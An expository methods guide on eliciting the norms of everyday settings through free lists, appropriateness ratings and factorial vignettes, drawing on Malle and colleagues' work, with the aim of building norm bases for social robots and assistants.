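# Survey and free-listing methods for eliciting the norms of a setting

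## What a setting-specific norm is, and the ways of asking about it

The norms of a setting are the rules about what people must, may and must not do in a recurring kind of place and occasion, such as a library visit, a restaurant meal or a clinic appointment. People follow many of these rules without having seen them written down, which makes them hard to teach to a newcomer and even harder to teach to a machine. Social scientists use surveys to elicit the rules from people who know them, mainly through free lists, appropriateness ratings and scenario vignettes.

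A woman walks into a public library from the street with a coffee and lowers her voice in the middle of a sentence. Her cup has a lid, and she has silenced her phone. She chooses a table with a free end over the chair next to a stranger, and she keeps her feet off the seat opposite. When her phone buzzes, she takes the call outside. Before she leaves, she stands in line at the desk to check out a book.

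She could have read some of this on the wall. The guidelines of Montgomery County Public Libraries, in Maryland, include phones on vibrate, lids on drinks and feet off the chairs, but they don't cover the chair next to the stranger or the line at the desk. Norms can also hold when nobody is watching. The psychologists Aarts and Dijksterhuis, in *The Silence of the Library*, start from the observation that people keep the noise down even behind a bookshelf, where nobody is influencing them directly.

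### A working definition

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, has developed a definition of norms with several groups of co-authors. It suits survey work because researchers can ask about nearly every part of it. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) defines a norm as an instruction, within a community, to do or not do some action in some context. For an instruction to count as a norm, enough members must follow it, and enough must demand of each other, to some degree, that they do so.

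They write this as a tuple, an ordered set of terms: N = (S, C, A, D_f, P). The visitor went outside because of the rule against phone calls at the reading tables. The terms for that rule are as follows.

- S is the community, here the people who use and staff one town library. Other communities may differ, and their written policies suggest that they do. UNM-Los Alamos' *Library Use Policy*, from a campus of the University of New Mexico, makes the library a "no cell phone zone" and sends callers outside, while Montgomery County asks only for a reasonable volume.
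- C is the context: sitting at a reading table, as a visitor, during opening hours. It takes in more than the room. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, count the time, the kind of event, the people present and the actor's own role. The tuple has no separate slot for role, so a librarian answering the desk phone a few feet away is in a different context.
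- A is the action, holding a phone conversation. The term is broad enough for omissions and mental acts as well.
- D_f is the deontic operator D, which marks the action as required, forbidden or allowed, together with its force f, the strength of the demand. The 2020 paper offers a single scale for both, from −1 for the strongest prohibitions through 0 for permissions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. Phone calls might sit at −0.6.
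- P is prevalence, the extent to which the community obeys. If nine in ten visitors who get a call take it outside, P is 0.9.

The two numbers are invented. A real study would estimate them, and an estimate may be an interval where the evidence is thin. The scale varies between papers. In 2019, Malle and colleagues used a scale from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed), with 0.5 for permitted. A value x on the later scale equals (x + 1)/2 on the earlier one, so −0.6 becomes 0.2. In the same paper, Malle and colleagues also mention a proposal to treat prevalence as the width of the interval around the deontic value. That seems a mistake for survey work, because a wide interval could then mean either that many visitors ignore the rule or that the researcher questioned too few of them.

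Force and prevalence correspond to the two conditions in the definition, and a norm can have one without much of the other. When a norm is in decline, people may go on demanding conduct that fewer and fewer of them show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives a harder case, Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, hunter-gatherers who, when starving, hunted alone so that nobody could make them share the catch. There was little sharing to observe, yet only a norm of sharing explains why they hunted alone. A definition that requires people to follow the norm would exclude this one, unless it counted only the occasions when somebody actually faced the demand. Asking what people do is therefore no substitute for asking what they demand.

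The definition does not require punishment. Malle, Bello and Scheutz argue that a norm would still be a norm if the community had never needed a sanction to uphold it, in reply to theorists who hold that norms require sanctions. Leaving out punishment makes the researcher's job easier, because a respondent who has never seen anyone scolded for a phone call can still report that people expect callers to leave the room.

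### Preferences, values and written rules

Many coffee drinkers add milk, but none of them insists that others do the same, so Malle and colleagues class the habit as a widespread preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm. In the library, a crowd at the window tables shows only where people like to sit. Shared habits such as brushing one's teeth in the morning are not norms either, since people don't do them to meet others' expectations. A reader may believe that everyone ought to whisper even in the lobby, but if nobody else demands it, the belief is a private conviction rather than a norm of the library.

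Values, such as honesty or loyalty, are ideals that many different actions can serve. The Montgomery County guidelines begin with a value, "Choose civility", followed by rules about shoes, skateboards and lids. Values and norms are not sharply separated, and Malle, Rosen and colleagues count "showing respect" as a norm, at the abstract end of the range. A useful test of whether a machine can apply a norm is whether someone can name the action and the context. "Show respect" fails this test until respondents explain what it means at a reading table.

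Written rules are the easiest of these to mistake for norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), norms are informal because they can influence behavior without being codified, although laws do sometimes codify them. A written rule, in turn, may have little support among the people it applies to. Montgomery County forbids loitering, which it defines as remaining in the library when not engaged in library-related activities. Taken literally, that covers a man who waits out a rain shower by the door, but others in the building might not hold it against him.

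A library can also rewrite its rules whenever it likes, but norms are harder to change on purpose. Cambridge Public Library's *Food and Drink Policy for the Public* (2022), for example, allows food wherever there is no carpet, and the library could replace that policy next month. Posted rules are worth collecting as candidate norms, but the researcher still has to find out which of them people hold each other to.

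### Prescription, prohibition, permission

A norm can be a prescription, a prohibition or a permission. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle expresses these as "one should", "one must not" and "one may".

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, relates the three exactly. O(p) means "it is obligatory that p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, in which p is impermissible if O(not-p) holds, permissible if O(not-p) does not hold, and optional if neither O(p) nor O(not-p) holds. The permissible therefore includes both the obligatory and the optional. For example, a visitor who must return a borrowed book is also permitted to return it.

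A respondent who is asked "What are you allowed to do here?" can correctly answer "return books", although returning them is a duty. The zero point on Malle's scale is narrower than "allowed" because it covers only optional actions. A norm set that gives each action a single operator also needs this narrower sense, or every prescribed action would be listed again as a permission.

By the same definitions, "you must not talk" and "you must be silent" are the same norm, because both rule out talking. They differ for someone deciding what to do next, because a prescription specifies an action, while a prohibition only excludes one and leaves the rest open. A list of prohibitions for a library could be extended indefinitely (no horses, no fireworks), and a visitor who read it would still not know how to borrow a book.

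Within each form, norms differ in deontic force, from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". In Malle's example, talking on the phone on a train is less strongly prohibited than pushing another passenger to the ground. English has enough of these words, in a stable enough order, for them to serve as a measuring scale. Force matters most when norms conflict, because someone then has to judge which violation is worse.

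### One rule, three instruments

Suppose a researcher wants to use a free list to learn about phone calls at the reading tables. Without mentioning phones, she shows respondents a picture of the room and asks, using the wording from *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021), "What are you not allowed to do here?" They write down whatever comes to mind, in order. Few people are used to answering in lists, so *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* suggests a warm-up question, such as naming all the animals one can think of. It also advises interviewers to record the answers verbatim. One respondent might offer "eat, shout, talk on the phone, tear out pages". This gives the researcher the phone rule in the respondent's own words and its position in the list, but not how strongly anyone insists on it. If the next respondent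 leaves it out, she can't tell from the list whether he thinks calls are fine or forgot about them.

For an appropriateness rating, the researcher names a behavior and a situation, such as talking on the phone in a library, and respondents rate on a numerical scale how appropriate the behavior is there. She can ask the same question about other behaviors, such as eating or laughing, and other situations, such as being in a park or a restaurant. The answers fill a behavior–situation matrix, a table with the ratings for one pairing in each cell. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) used a survey of this kind in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* to map 150 everyday norms across 90 societies. Such ratings concern injunctive norms, meaning ideas about how one should behave, as *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*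 makes clear. The number in each cell does not include an operator such as "must" or "may". A very low average for phone calls points to a prohibition, but a high average for reading leaves open whether a visitor must read or may choose to.

A vignette is a short description of a concrete case. In a factorial survey the researcher writes many versions of it by varying several features, called dimensions, each of which takes one of a few values, called levels. *Using a Factorial Survey to Estimate the Relative Importance of Well-Being Dimensions* describes the usual procedure: respondents rate each version, and a statistical model separates out the effect of each level. For the phone rule, a visitor's phone rings at a reading table and she answers it. The caller is either a hospital or a friend, the neighboring tables are either empty or full, and she either whispers or speaks normally. Two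 levels on each of three dimensions make eight vignettes. With each feature coded 1 or 0, the simplest model is

rating = b₀ + b₁ · hospital + b₂ · empty + b₃ · whisper + error.

If respondents rate acceptability from 1 to 7 and b₁ is 1.5, a call from the hospital raises the rating by 1.5 points when the other features stay the same. The method measures the effect of a feature without requiring respondents to state that effect or even be aware of it. Sociologists have long used the method this way. *Psychological, situational and application-related determinants of the intention to self-test* cites a review of 106 articles on factorial surveys, 62 of which measured normative judgments.

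The three instruments fill different parts of the tuple. Free lists supply the actions, and the wording of the question supplies the operator. Ratings give a rough value for D_f for a given action and context, and vignettes show which details of the context change that value. To measure prevalence, the researcher also has to ask how many visitors actually step outside, or count them. The researcher sets the community beforehand by choosing whom to ask and whose norms they are to report.

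### What a designer does with the answers

*Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) proposes that robots acting as collaborators or social partners must be able to learn, represent and apply norms. A software assistant that acts on people's behalf needs the same abilities. The 2019 paper by Malle and colleagues gives several reasons why watching and copying people is not enough to learn norms. People who comply with a prohibition usually leave nothing to observe. Visible behavior may also reflect a desire rather than a norm. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream because they want it, but they stand in line for it because of a norm. Without information about roles, a machine observing a classroom would mistake the teacher's behavior for repeated rule-breaking. Learning by trial and error would expose people in the setting,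 such as visitors to a library, to the machine's mistakes.

They propose a hybrid approach. Researchers identify the norms for a particular role and community in advance, designers build them in as a starting norm base, and the machine revises them through instruction, observation and feedback. Even a few norms for a robot that assists nurses soon need conditions. The robot should be quiet in a patient's room, but with only that norm it would ignore patients, so it should also answer if the patient asks a question and announce itself if it is delivering medication.

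None of these answers is enough to justify having a robot follow a norm. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out that norms are patterns of behavior that people follow because others expect them to, and that such patterns need not be good. A careful survey might find that visitors to a library expect the staff to watch shabbily dressed people more closely. Even if the finding were accurate, the designer would still have to decide whether a robot should act on it.

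The researcher first chooses a setting and a way to show it to respondents. Respondents then make free lists, and the researcher scores each item with a salience index, which combines how many people name it with how early they name it. Some norms are so ingrained that nobody lists them, and finding them takes separate techniques. The researcher then uses ratings to extend the inquiry across situations, and vignettes to test the conditions under which norms apply. The wording at each step has to draw out the community's norm rather than a private or flattering opinion, and interviews, observation and workshops can catch what the questionnaires miss. Finally, the researcher codes the answers into norm statements, decides whether a language model can help to predict or extend them, and assembles a norm set to test.

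## Choosing the setting and showing it to respondents

Respondents asked "What are you not allowed to do here?" may interpret "here" differently. One may think of the reading tables and another of the whole building, including the lobby and café, and both can answer correctly with different lists. Before asking anything, the researcher therefore decides how large a setting is, which settings to study, what role respondents take in them, and whether to present them in words, photographs, video or a simulation.

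### How finely to cut

A researcher studying a clinic could define the setting as the whole clinic, its waiting room, or the waiting room when a patient is in distress. If she asks about "a clinic", she will mostly get rules that apply anywhere in the building, such as being polite. Asking about a waiting room with a patient in distress will get more specific answers, but she will then need separate settings for a crying child, a man who has waited three hours, and an endless number of other situations.

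*The geo domain* (Falcinelli, Fini and colleagues, 2024) describes 1983 experiments by the psychologists Tversky and Hemenway, in which 210 participants received photographs and verbal descriptions of scenes and listed the attributes, activities and parts that suited each. The scenes ranged from general ("indoors") through a middle level ("school") to specific ("elementary school"). Participants listed significantly more for the middle level than for the general one, but only slightly more for the specific level than for the middle one. They also preferred middle-level words when naming photographs.

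Participants listed activities that were "appropriate" in a scene, and Malle and colleagues take the lists as evidence about norms as well as about categories. Such a list mixes duties with permissions and leaves out prohibitions, but there is no obvious reason why the specificity of the setting's name should matter only for lists of this kind. "Library" is then a better starting point than "public building", and "branch library" would probably add little. But a more specific name can change which rules respondents list even when it adds few. They might name as many rules for a university library as for a children's library, and a machine that had learned one list would act inappropriately in the other library.

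*Visual scenes are categorized by function* suggests splitting a setting when people can do different things in its parts. The study used actions from the American Time Use Survey to measure how much kinds of scene differ in what people can do there. That difference correlated at 0.50 with how far apart people placed the scenes as categories, against 0.33 for a measure based on the objects in them. By this criterion, the reading tables and the checkout desk are separate settings, while two reading rooms with different furniture are one. The patient in distress does not make the waiting room a new setting, because people there can do much the same things as before, although which of those things are proper changes. Distress is better treated as a condition that affects the waiting room's norms and that the researcher can vary in vignettes.

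A researcher who needs finer settings can divide the occasion into steps. Tversky and Hemenway divide a restaurant meal into being seated, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. She could similarly divide a library visit into coming in, finding a seat, reading, asking for help and checking out. Respondents can answer for each step without learning an unfamiliar category. No theory establishes where to divide an occasion, and Malle and colleagues call the question of what distinguishes two contexts one of the thorniest in cognitive science.

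### Which settings to include

For their own study, Malle and colleagues began with a corpus of 40 physical contexts typical of contemporary culture, among them a classroom, an elevator, a restaurant and a library. They sorted these on three dimensions: public or private, work or recreation, and human-made or natural. They kept only the public ones, which they thought most likely to have norms that people share, and drew equal numbers from the four combinations of the other two dimensions. Within these they chose scenes that were familiar to many people, distinct from each other and easy to capture in a picture. They ended up with two sets of four:

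- a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant and a public restroom;
- a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library.

Sorting settings this way keeps a researcher from choosing eight offices without noticing. But a setting can fit more than one category. A library, for example, is a place of work for a student studying for an exam and a place of recreation for a retiree reading a newspaper.

Each criterion also has a drawback. Excluding private contexts excludes homes. Choosing distinct scenes affects how specific to one place the norms seem. Specificity would probably be lower across eight eating establishments than across distinct scenes, since a diner and a French restaurant share rules about ordering and paying that a cave and a boardroom do not. Malle and colleagues suggest the opposite, writing that specificity "may have been lower" in their sample. They also concede that dangerous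 settings might bring more prohibitions to mind than their eight scenes did.

When researchers prefer scenes that make good pictures, they are less likely to choose settings that people recognize by what they know rather than by what they see. *What Modifies the Expression of Personality Tendencies?* (Saucier, Bel-Bahar and Fernandez, 2007) adopts a division of situations into three levels. The physical level includes things like a street corner. The consensual level is what everyone present knows, for example that they are at a funeral and not at a party. The subjective level is what the situation means to one person, who may be tired or may think somebody resembles her father. A camera records the physical level best. Four strangers at a library table and four members of a reading group might look the same in a photograph, although their norms about talking are nearly opposite.

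A varied sample of settings suits a psychologist who wants to generalize about norms, but a designer needs to cover the settings in which the machine will work. For a machine that assists in a library, these might be the entrance, the desk, the reading tables, the children's corner and the last ten minutes before closing.

Users of the library can name settings that the researcher would overlook. Saucier and colleagues had 77 students complete sentences such as "I'm most likely to be emotional when ___" for 50 adjectives, and obtained more than 7,000 descriptions of situations. The descriptions fell into at least four domains: locations, associations (roughly, the company one is in), activities, and processes that a person passively experiences. A library researcher could similarly ask visitors to complete "People here are most likely to annoy each other when ___", and add the printer to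 the sample of settings if many answers mention it.

### Who the respondent is in the scene

In a restaurant, the waiter must bring the check and the customer must pay it. Respondents who don't know which role they have will mix both sets of duties in their lists, and the researcher may not be able to separate them afterwards. Malle and colleagues therefore began each trial with a sentence that assigned a role, such as "You are a farm worker doing this". Respondents saw the sentence alone for two seconds, then the picture of the harvest beneath it, and then the question.

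Telling respondents to answer in a role doesn't give them experience of it. Nearly everyone has been a customer, but few people have harvested vegetables for a living. A patient who answers as a nurse will mostly report what patients expect of nurses. Those expectations are useful for designing a robot that assists nurses, because patients will make demands on it too, but they don't replace asking nurses. It seems safer to keep respondents in a role they have held and ask about the other roles from there: "You are a patient in this waiting room. What is the nurse supposed to do?" The answers will still describe a human nurse, and people may not demand the same of a machine.

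### Four ways to present a setting

The table compares the four formats for the reading tables of a library.

| Format | What it fixes | What respondents must imagine | Stray details | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal label | The kind of place | The room, the hour, the other people | Few, apart from associations of the words | A line of text |
| Photograph | Layout, light, furniture, who is present | Sound, and what happened before and after | Signs, clothing, the style of the building | A picture for every version, and permission from anyone in it |
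| Video | Also sound, gestures and the order of events | Being there in person | Accents, tone of voice, quality of the acting | Script, actors and editing, with a new take for every change |
| Immersive simulation | Also the respondent's position and what happens when she acts | That the people around her are real | Stiff faces, awkward controls, the novelty of a headset | Programming and equipment, usually with fewer respondents |

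A label is quick to read, but small changes in its wording can change the answers. Falcinelli and colleagues describe experiments in which US students listed examples of geographic categories. Those asked for a kind of "geographic feature" listed mountains, rivers and lakes, while those asked for a "geographic object" listed maps, atlases and globes. Similarly, respondents might list shelves for "a library" and the steps of borrowing a book for "a library visit". A longer written description reduces the guesswork but takes longer to read.

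A photograph leads the respondent to answer about a particular library instead of the one she had in mind. If it shows her own branch, she may report that branch's house rules. Familiarity can also make answers more detailed. Falcinelli and colleagues report that residents of two regions of Portugal, who watched videos of both, used more landform terms for the landscape they knew better.

People also tend to list what they can see first. In a Swiss study in the same review, people at two mountain sites and in a city park said what there was for them in a landscape. They often named what they could see, then drew on their memory of a familiar place. "Mountains" was the most salient term at the mountain sites but only the sixth in the park. A sign about food at the edge of a library photograph would probably lead many respondents to list food. However, the norms people list need not just reflect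 what a picture brings to mind. When Malle and colleagues asked other people simply what came to mind in the restaurant scene, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched a common association.

The Swiss study is also relevant to a simpler option, interviewing people in the library itself. Respondents see and hear the real place with little effort from the researcher, but someone who answers during story hour sees a different scene from someone who answers on a quiet evening.

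Several datasets for training or testing machines use pictures or video. For MANNERS-DB, people rated how appropriate a robot's actions would be in computer-generated living rooms. NormLens pairs photographs with actions for people to judge, and EgoNormia uses first-person video clips. These datasets show that people can judge conduct from images, but they were not designed to test whether the same people would have judged a written description differently.

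### The same judgment in two formats

The most detailed comparison concerns fear of crime. Eifler and Petzold (2022), in *Fear of the Dark?*, invited all of the roughly 20,000 students at a German university to a web survey about safety in public places. They combined five features of a place, such as lighting, litter and the presence of teenagers, into 48 situations, and made a short text and a photograph of each. Students received one of the two formats at random. Each student rated eight situations by answering "How safe would you feel in this situation?" on a scale from 0 (very safe) to 3 (very unsafe). The analysis covered 8,129 judgments by 1,019 students.

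The averages were almost identical, 1.16 for texts and 1.17 for photographs, but some features had different effects in the two formats. Compared with a brightly lit place, a gloomy one without cameras raised feelings of unsafety by 0.27 points in the texts and 0.58 in the photographs. Graffiti and litter had a larger effect in the texts (0.40) than in the photographs (0.23). Teenagers hanging around and drinking had nearly the same effect in both (0.78 and 0.77).

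One plausible explanation is that a text gives every feature its own phrase, so nobody overlooks the litter, whereas darkness fills the whole photograph. If the same is true of norms, a researcher could use either format to get an average rating for phone calls at the reading tables, but the format could change her estimate of how much it matters that the neighboring seats are taken.

Dual coding theory gave Eifler and Petzold a reason to expect photographs to do better. According to the theory, people process a text first as language and only then as an image, so different readers may picture different places, while a photograph shows everyone the same one. But answers varied somewhat more between respondents in the photograph group. Perhaps these students saw the same square and differed in how much it frightened them, but the result does not support the hope that a picture makes respondents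 agree. The analysis covers only students who said they could imagine themselves in the situations, although including the others made little difference.

In *Presentation Format Differences in Factorial Surveys*, Eifler, Petzold and Verbeek-Teres (2023) used data from the same survey and found that students finished about 54 seconds sooner with photographs and were about 18 percentage points less likely to call the survey tiring, but were no less likely to drop out.

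The evidence on video is thinner. Eifler and Petzold knew of only two earlier studies that had systematically compared written and visual versions, and both used video. In the first, Rashotte (2003) had people read about social events or watch them on tape. Viewers picked up nonverbal behavior more clearly and needed less information to form an impression of it, but they used the same information as readers when they evaluated the people involved. The second, *Evaluating the Validity of Self-Reported Deviant Behavior Using Vignette Analyses* (Eifler, 2007), compared vignette answers with observed behavior. Written vignettes overestimated how often people cross on a red light and underestimated how often they cycle through one. Both formats overestimated how often people ignore a lost letter, but the visual one came closer. Because the written version erred in both directions, a researcher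 could not correct its estimates with a single adjustment.

None of these studies compares how different ways of presenting a setting affect the norms people report for it. They measured fear, impressions of people and rule-breaking, and none tested a bare label or an immersive simulation. We therefore have to infer from them how a list of library norms would differ if respondents read the words "a library", saw a photograph of one or viewed a simulation of one in a headset.

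### Choosing a format and piloting it

A reasonable rule is to use the simplest format that shows what the norm depends on. A label is enough for the general rules of a place that all respondents know. A photograph with a sentence assigning a role is better if the norm depends on the room, as with putting feet on chairs or sitting next to a stranger. Video is worth the expense when tone of voice or the order of events matters, for example when a librarian has to interrupt someone. Simulation suits norms about distance and timing, such as how closely to stand behind the person at the desk. Malle and colleagues also plan to use virtual reality to test robots safely.

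Researchers can combine formats. If respondents must not miss a condition, the researcher should state it in words beneath the picture. She should also use the same format for all the settings being compared. Otherwise, answers about the library and the clinic may differ only because one was shown as a photograph and the other as a label. Giving each respondent one of two or three photographs of different libraries will show whether an answer depends on libraries in general or on one particular picture.

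A pilot with fifteen or twenty people from the intended community can then check that they see the setting the researcher had in mind. She shows them the material exactly as in the main study, with the role sentence, but holds back the question about norms. Instead she asks:

1. "Where are you, and what is going on?"
2. "Who are you in this scene?"
3. "What did you notice first?"

They answer in their own words, and she counts how many name the intended place, occasion and role. If more than one or two in ten name something else, she should change the picture or the wording and try again. The third answer shows which stray details people noticed, such as the sign about food. If she is preparing written and pictured versions of the same scene, she also needs people to judge whether the two match, as 15 trained graduate students did for Eifler and Petzold.

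A researcher can take two further questions from Eifler and colleagues, who asked respondents whether they had been able to put themselves in the situations and whether they had been in a similar one often, once or twice, or never. If many answer "never", the researcher is collecting guesses about the setting and should recruit people who know it. The question about putting oneself in the situation can't replace the open questions, because a respondent who mistakes the library for a bookstore may have no trouble imagining herself there.

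## Collecting free lists of what people must and must not do

Once a pilot shows that people recognize the setting, the researcher can ask the question about norms that she held back. A free list is a good first step in a setting that is new to her because she doesn't need to know any of the norms beforehand.

### The procedure

These steps follow the 2021 study by Malle and colleagues, with some additions from anthropologists, who have long used free lists to study subjects such as plants, diseases and kinship.

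1. Recruit people from the community whose norms the machine will have to follow. For a town library, that means people who use it, with the staff as a separate group.
2. Explain the task and run a practice trial on an unrelated topic.
3. Show the respondent's role ("You are a visitor reading in this library") and then the setting.
4. Ask one question and leave it on the screen: "What are you supposed to do here?" for prescriptions, "What are you allowed to do here?" for permissions, or "What are you not allowed to do here?" for prohibitions.
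5. Have respondents type one answer per line, or have an interviewer write the answers down.
6. Save each answer with its position in the list. People tend to begin with the items that are most accessible to them, and these are often the most widely shared, as Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017), in *AnthroTools*, explain. Their software reads a table with one row per answer and columns for the respondent, the position and the answer.
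7. Stop when the time is up or the respondent has nothing to add, and go on to the next setting. The order of settings should be random.

*Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* advises interviewers to wait until the list is finished before asking about unclear answers. An interviewer who interrupts to ask what "no bags" means may miss the rules that would have come next. For *Local perceptions of mental health in Iran, Semnan Province*, interviewers used a two-column form. They wrote the respondent's exact words on the left and, once the respondent had run out of answers, added a one- or two-sentence description on the right. In a study of norms, interviewers could ask "When does that apply?" and write the answer in the right-hand column.

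### How many respondents, and which question for whom

A common rule of thumb, which *Practical Guidance* repeats, is that 20 interviews are enough for a homogeneous group, and that a comparison needs at least 20 in each group. Some arithmetic shows what a sample of that size can miss. If a share p of the community would list a norm when asked, and respondents answer independently, the chance that none of n respondents lists it is

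(1 − p)ⁿ.

With 20 respondents, a norm that one person in ten would list has a 12% chance of being missing from every list. For a norm that one in twenty would list, the chance is 36%, and reducing it below 5% takes 59 respondents. A rarely listed norm can still matter. For example, few library visitors might think to mention that one must leave when the fire alarm rings.

Malle and colleagues gave each respondent only one of the three questions. If the same people had answered all three, their lists would probably have affected each other. A visitor who has just listed "be quiet" as a duty might list "talk" as a prohibition because it follows from the same rule, or leave it out because she has already covered it. Using separate groups requires a sample two or three times as large. A researcher who can find only 20 nurses could ask each one about both duties and prohibitions, in random order,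 and check whether the lists that came first differ from those that came second.

### Time limits, and typed or spoken answers

Respondents in the 2021 study had up to 60 seconds per scene. Two thirds of their answers came in the first 30 seconds, and most people stopped before the time was up. In *Culture… One Step at a Time*, the anthropologist John Gatewood recommends about 90 seconds when US college students list things like trees or musical instruments. Without a limit, people list the first few items quickly and then slow down sharply, and some take ten minutes. Many start apologizing for their short lists or resent being shown the limits of their memory.

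Thirty seconds may be enough for a psychologist who wants to know which norms come to mind first. A designer also needs the less obvious norms, which tend to come late. Sixty or 90 seconds followed by a prompt suits her better, with more time for people who type slowly. Gatewood's other way of ending the task, a maximum number of items, works with hundreds of respondents but would cut off the late answers the designer needs.

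Typing rather than speaking seems to make little difference to which items are most prominent. Gravlee, Bernard and colleagues (2013), in *Mode Effects in Free-list Elicitation*, randomly assigned 318 students to make lists in an interview, on paper or online. Some listed racial and ethnic groups and others listed things that mothers do. The same items were salient in all three formats, but the median list length differed. Follow-up prompts widened the differences for racial and ethnic groups and removed them for things that mothers do. The norms of a library are probably more like things that mothers do, because neither has a standard inventory. If so, a web form with prompts should yield lists about as long as those from an interview.

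Spoken answers contain more words than typed ones, though not necessarily more norms. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* compared ways to interview people online and found that audio and video interviews produced almost twice as many words as chats and surveys. The extra words can be useful if they include a condition, as in "no talking, well, not on the phone anyway". Typed answers are more private. Quinlan (2005), in *Considerations for Collecting Freelists in the Field*, recommends written lists wherever people can read and write, and warns interviewers to keep bystanders from adding to a spoken list. In a clinic, the bystander might be the patient's husband or a passing nurse.

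### What people listed in eight scenes

Malle and colleagues recruited 121 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analyzed the answers of 119. Their average age was 35, and 82% were White. Each person saw four of the eight scenes and answered the same question about all four, so about 20 people answered each question about each scene. Two coders then merged answers with the same meaning, such as "be quiet" and "don't talk".

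For each scene and question, the researchers selected the ten norms that the most people listed. They defined agreement on a norm as the share of respondents who listed it, and called a norm unique if it was in the top ten for only one of the eight scenes.

| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of norms listed per scene | 6.37 | 7.03 | 4.95 |
| Mean agreement on the top ten | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
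| Share of top-ten norms unique to one scene | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |

People listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.66). Entries were about equally long for all three questions, and the gap remained when the researchers controlled for length, so it was not caused by prohibitions taking longer to write.

The low agreement figures may understate how many people hold each norm, because respondents had a minute to write down whatever occurred to them and could leave out norms they held. When the researchers later showed other people the common prescriptions in a recognition task, nearly everyone endorsed them. In the data that Malle and colleagues published in their 2020 robotics paper, agreement fell steeply, from an average of 77% of respondents listing a scene's most common prescription to 19% listing the tenth most common.

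Agreement on prohibitions was lower mostly because people listed fewer of them. Adding up the agreement on each of the ten most common norms gives the number of those norms that an average respondent listed. For prescriptions, this was about 3.7 of 6.4 answers (58%), and for prohibitions, about 2.7 of 5.0 (55%). The answers were therefore almost as likely to be common norms for prohibitions as for prescriptions.

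Norms with higher agreement tended to come earlier in the lists (r = −0.26). The correlation is modest, but it gives some support to salience indices such as Smith's S.

The permission question was a poor substitute for the prescription question. Anything obligatory is also permitted, so a list of permissions could in principle include every duty, but 37.5% of the top-ten prescriptions were missing from the top-ten permissions for the same scene. People apparently think more of their options than of their duties when they hear "allowed".

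The robotics paper should not count as a second study. It had 80 participants, about the number left of the 119 without the permission group. They saw the same eight scenes under the same time limit and answered only the prescription and prohibition questions. The share of unique prescriptions is 87.5% in both. The share of unique prohibitions is 46% in the robotics paper instead of 48.8%, a difference of two norms out of 80, perhaps because the researchers revised some of the coding.

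### The replication, and whether the lists contain norms

Malle and colleagues repeated the study with 120 new participants for each type of norm and a 30-second time limit. They also replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden", since people might have been slow to process the "not" in the original question. People again listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, agreed on them less and repeated them across more scenes. The pattern for prescriptions was the same whether the question used "should", "obligated" or "required".

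In the same study, they also asked two questions that were not about norms. One was what people would want to do in the scene, and the answers overlapped with the prescriptions but were clearly distinguishable from them, so respondents to the norm question were not just listing attractive activities. The other was what came to mind, and those answers were very different from the norms, as the restaurant scene showed. The paper only summarizes these results and gives no figures for how much the "want" lists overlapped with the prescriptions.

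Neither comparison rules out a third possibility, that people list what a place is for. The answers quoted in the robotics paper include "read a book" and "putting on sunscreen". A visitor who sits in a library without reading breaks no rule that others would enforce, and few people on a beach demand that strangers wear sunscreen. These answers are therefore doubtful norms by Malle's definition. They would also inflate the share of unique prescriptions, because each place has its own typical activities. Asking another group "What do people usually do here?" would show how much of a prescription list consists of such activities. An easier check is to ask, for each item on the finished list, whether anyone would mind if a visitor did not do it.

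### Why prohibitions come less readily

Malle and colleagues saw reasons to expect either result. Their data favored the idea that people entering a restaurant need the prescriptions at once, because only these tell them what to do next. Calling up every prohibition as well would waste effort, since most prohibitions concern things people would never have thought of doing. On this account, a prohibition comes to mind mainly when a person considers the forbidden action. The reason to expect the opposite result was that bad things often affect people more strongly than good ones, so prohibitions might have been the norms most closely tied to a scene.

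In their example, a beach that forbids nudity needs an explicit rule because some beaches permit it, but no beach needs a rule against murder, which is forbidden on all of them. Similarly, library visitors might list phone calls as forbidden, because they are tempted to make them, but never think to list setting fire to the newspapers.

The account explains the short lists well, and the results of the recognition task mostly fit it. The photographs may have contributed too. A picture of a jogging path suggests jogging but gives little hint of what is forbidden there, unless it shows somebody breaking a rule. A version of the study with verbal labels instead of pictures could test this.

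If the account is right, a researcher can get more prohibitions by giving people actions to consider. After the open list, she might ask, "Someone sits down at this table with a laptop and a sandwich. What are they not allowed to do?" Mentioning the sandwich hints at one answer, so she should choose objects that suggest many possible actions and keep these answers separate from the open list.

### What distorts a list

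A free list depends on how easily a person finds words as well as on what she knows. Wagner notes in *Free Listing Is a Reliable Method for Elucidating the Conceptual Structure* that psychologists use similar tasks, called semantic verbal fluency tasks, to study memory, language and their disorders. A patient who is tired or answering in a second language might list three norms where a nurse lists ten, but this would be weak evidence that the patient recognizes fewer. The content of the lists is more dependable. Wagner compared five sets of free lists about music, from samples that differed to varying degrees in language, time and place, and found the most important terms in all five. It is therefore safer to compare patients and nurses by the norms at the top of their lists than by the number they name.

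Respondents who list many norms also supply most of the rare ones. Ranking norms by how many people mention them keeps one talkative visitor from dominating the top of the list, but the bottom may still be largely that visitor's opinions.

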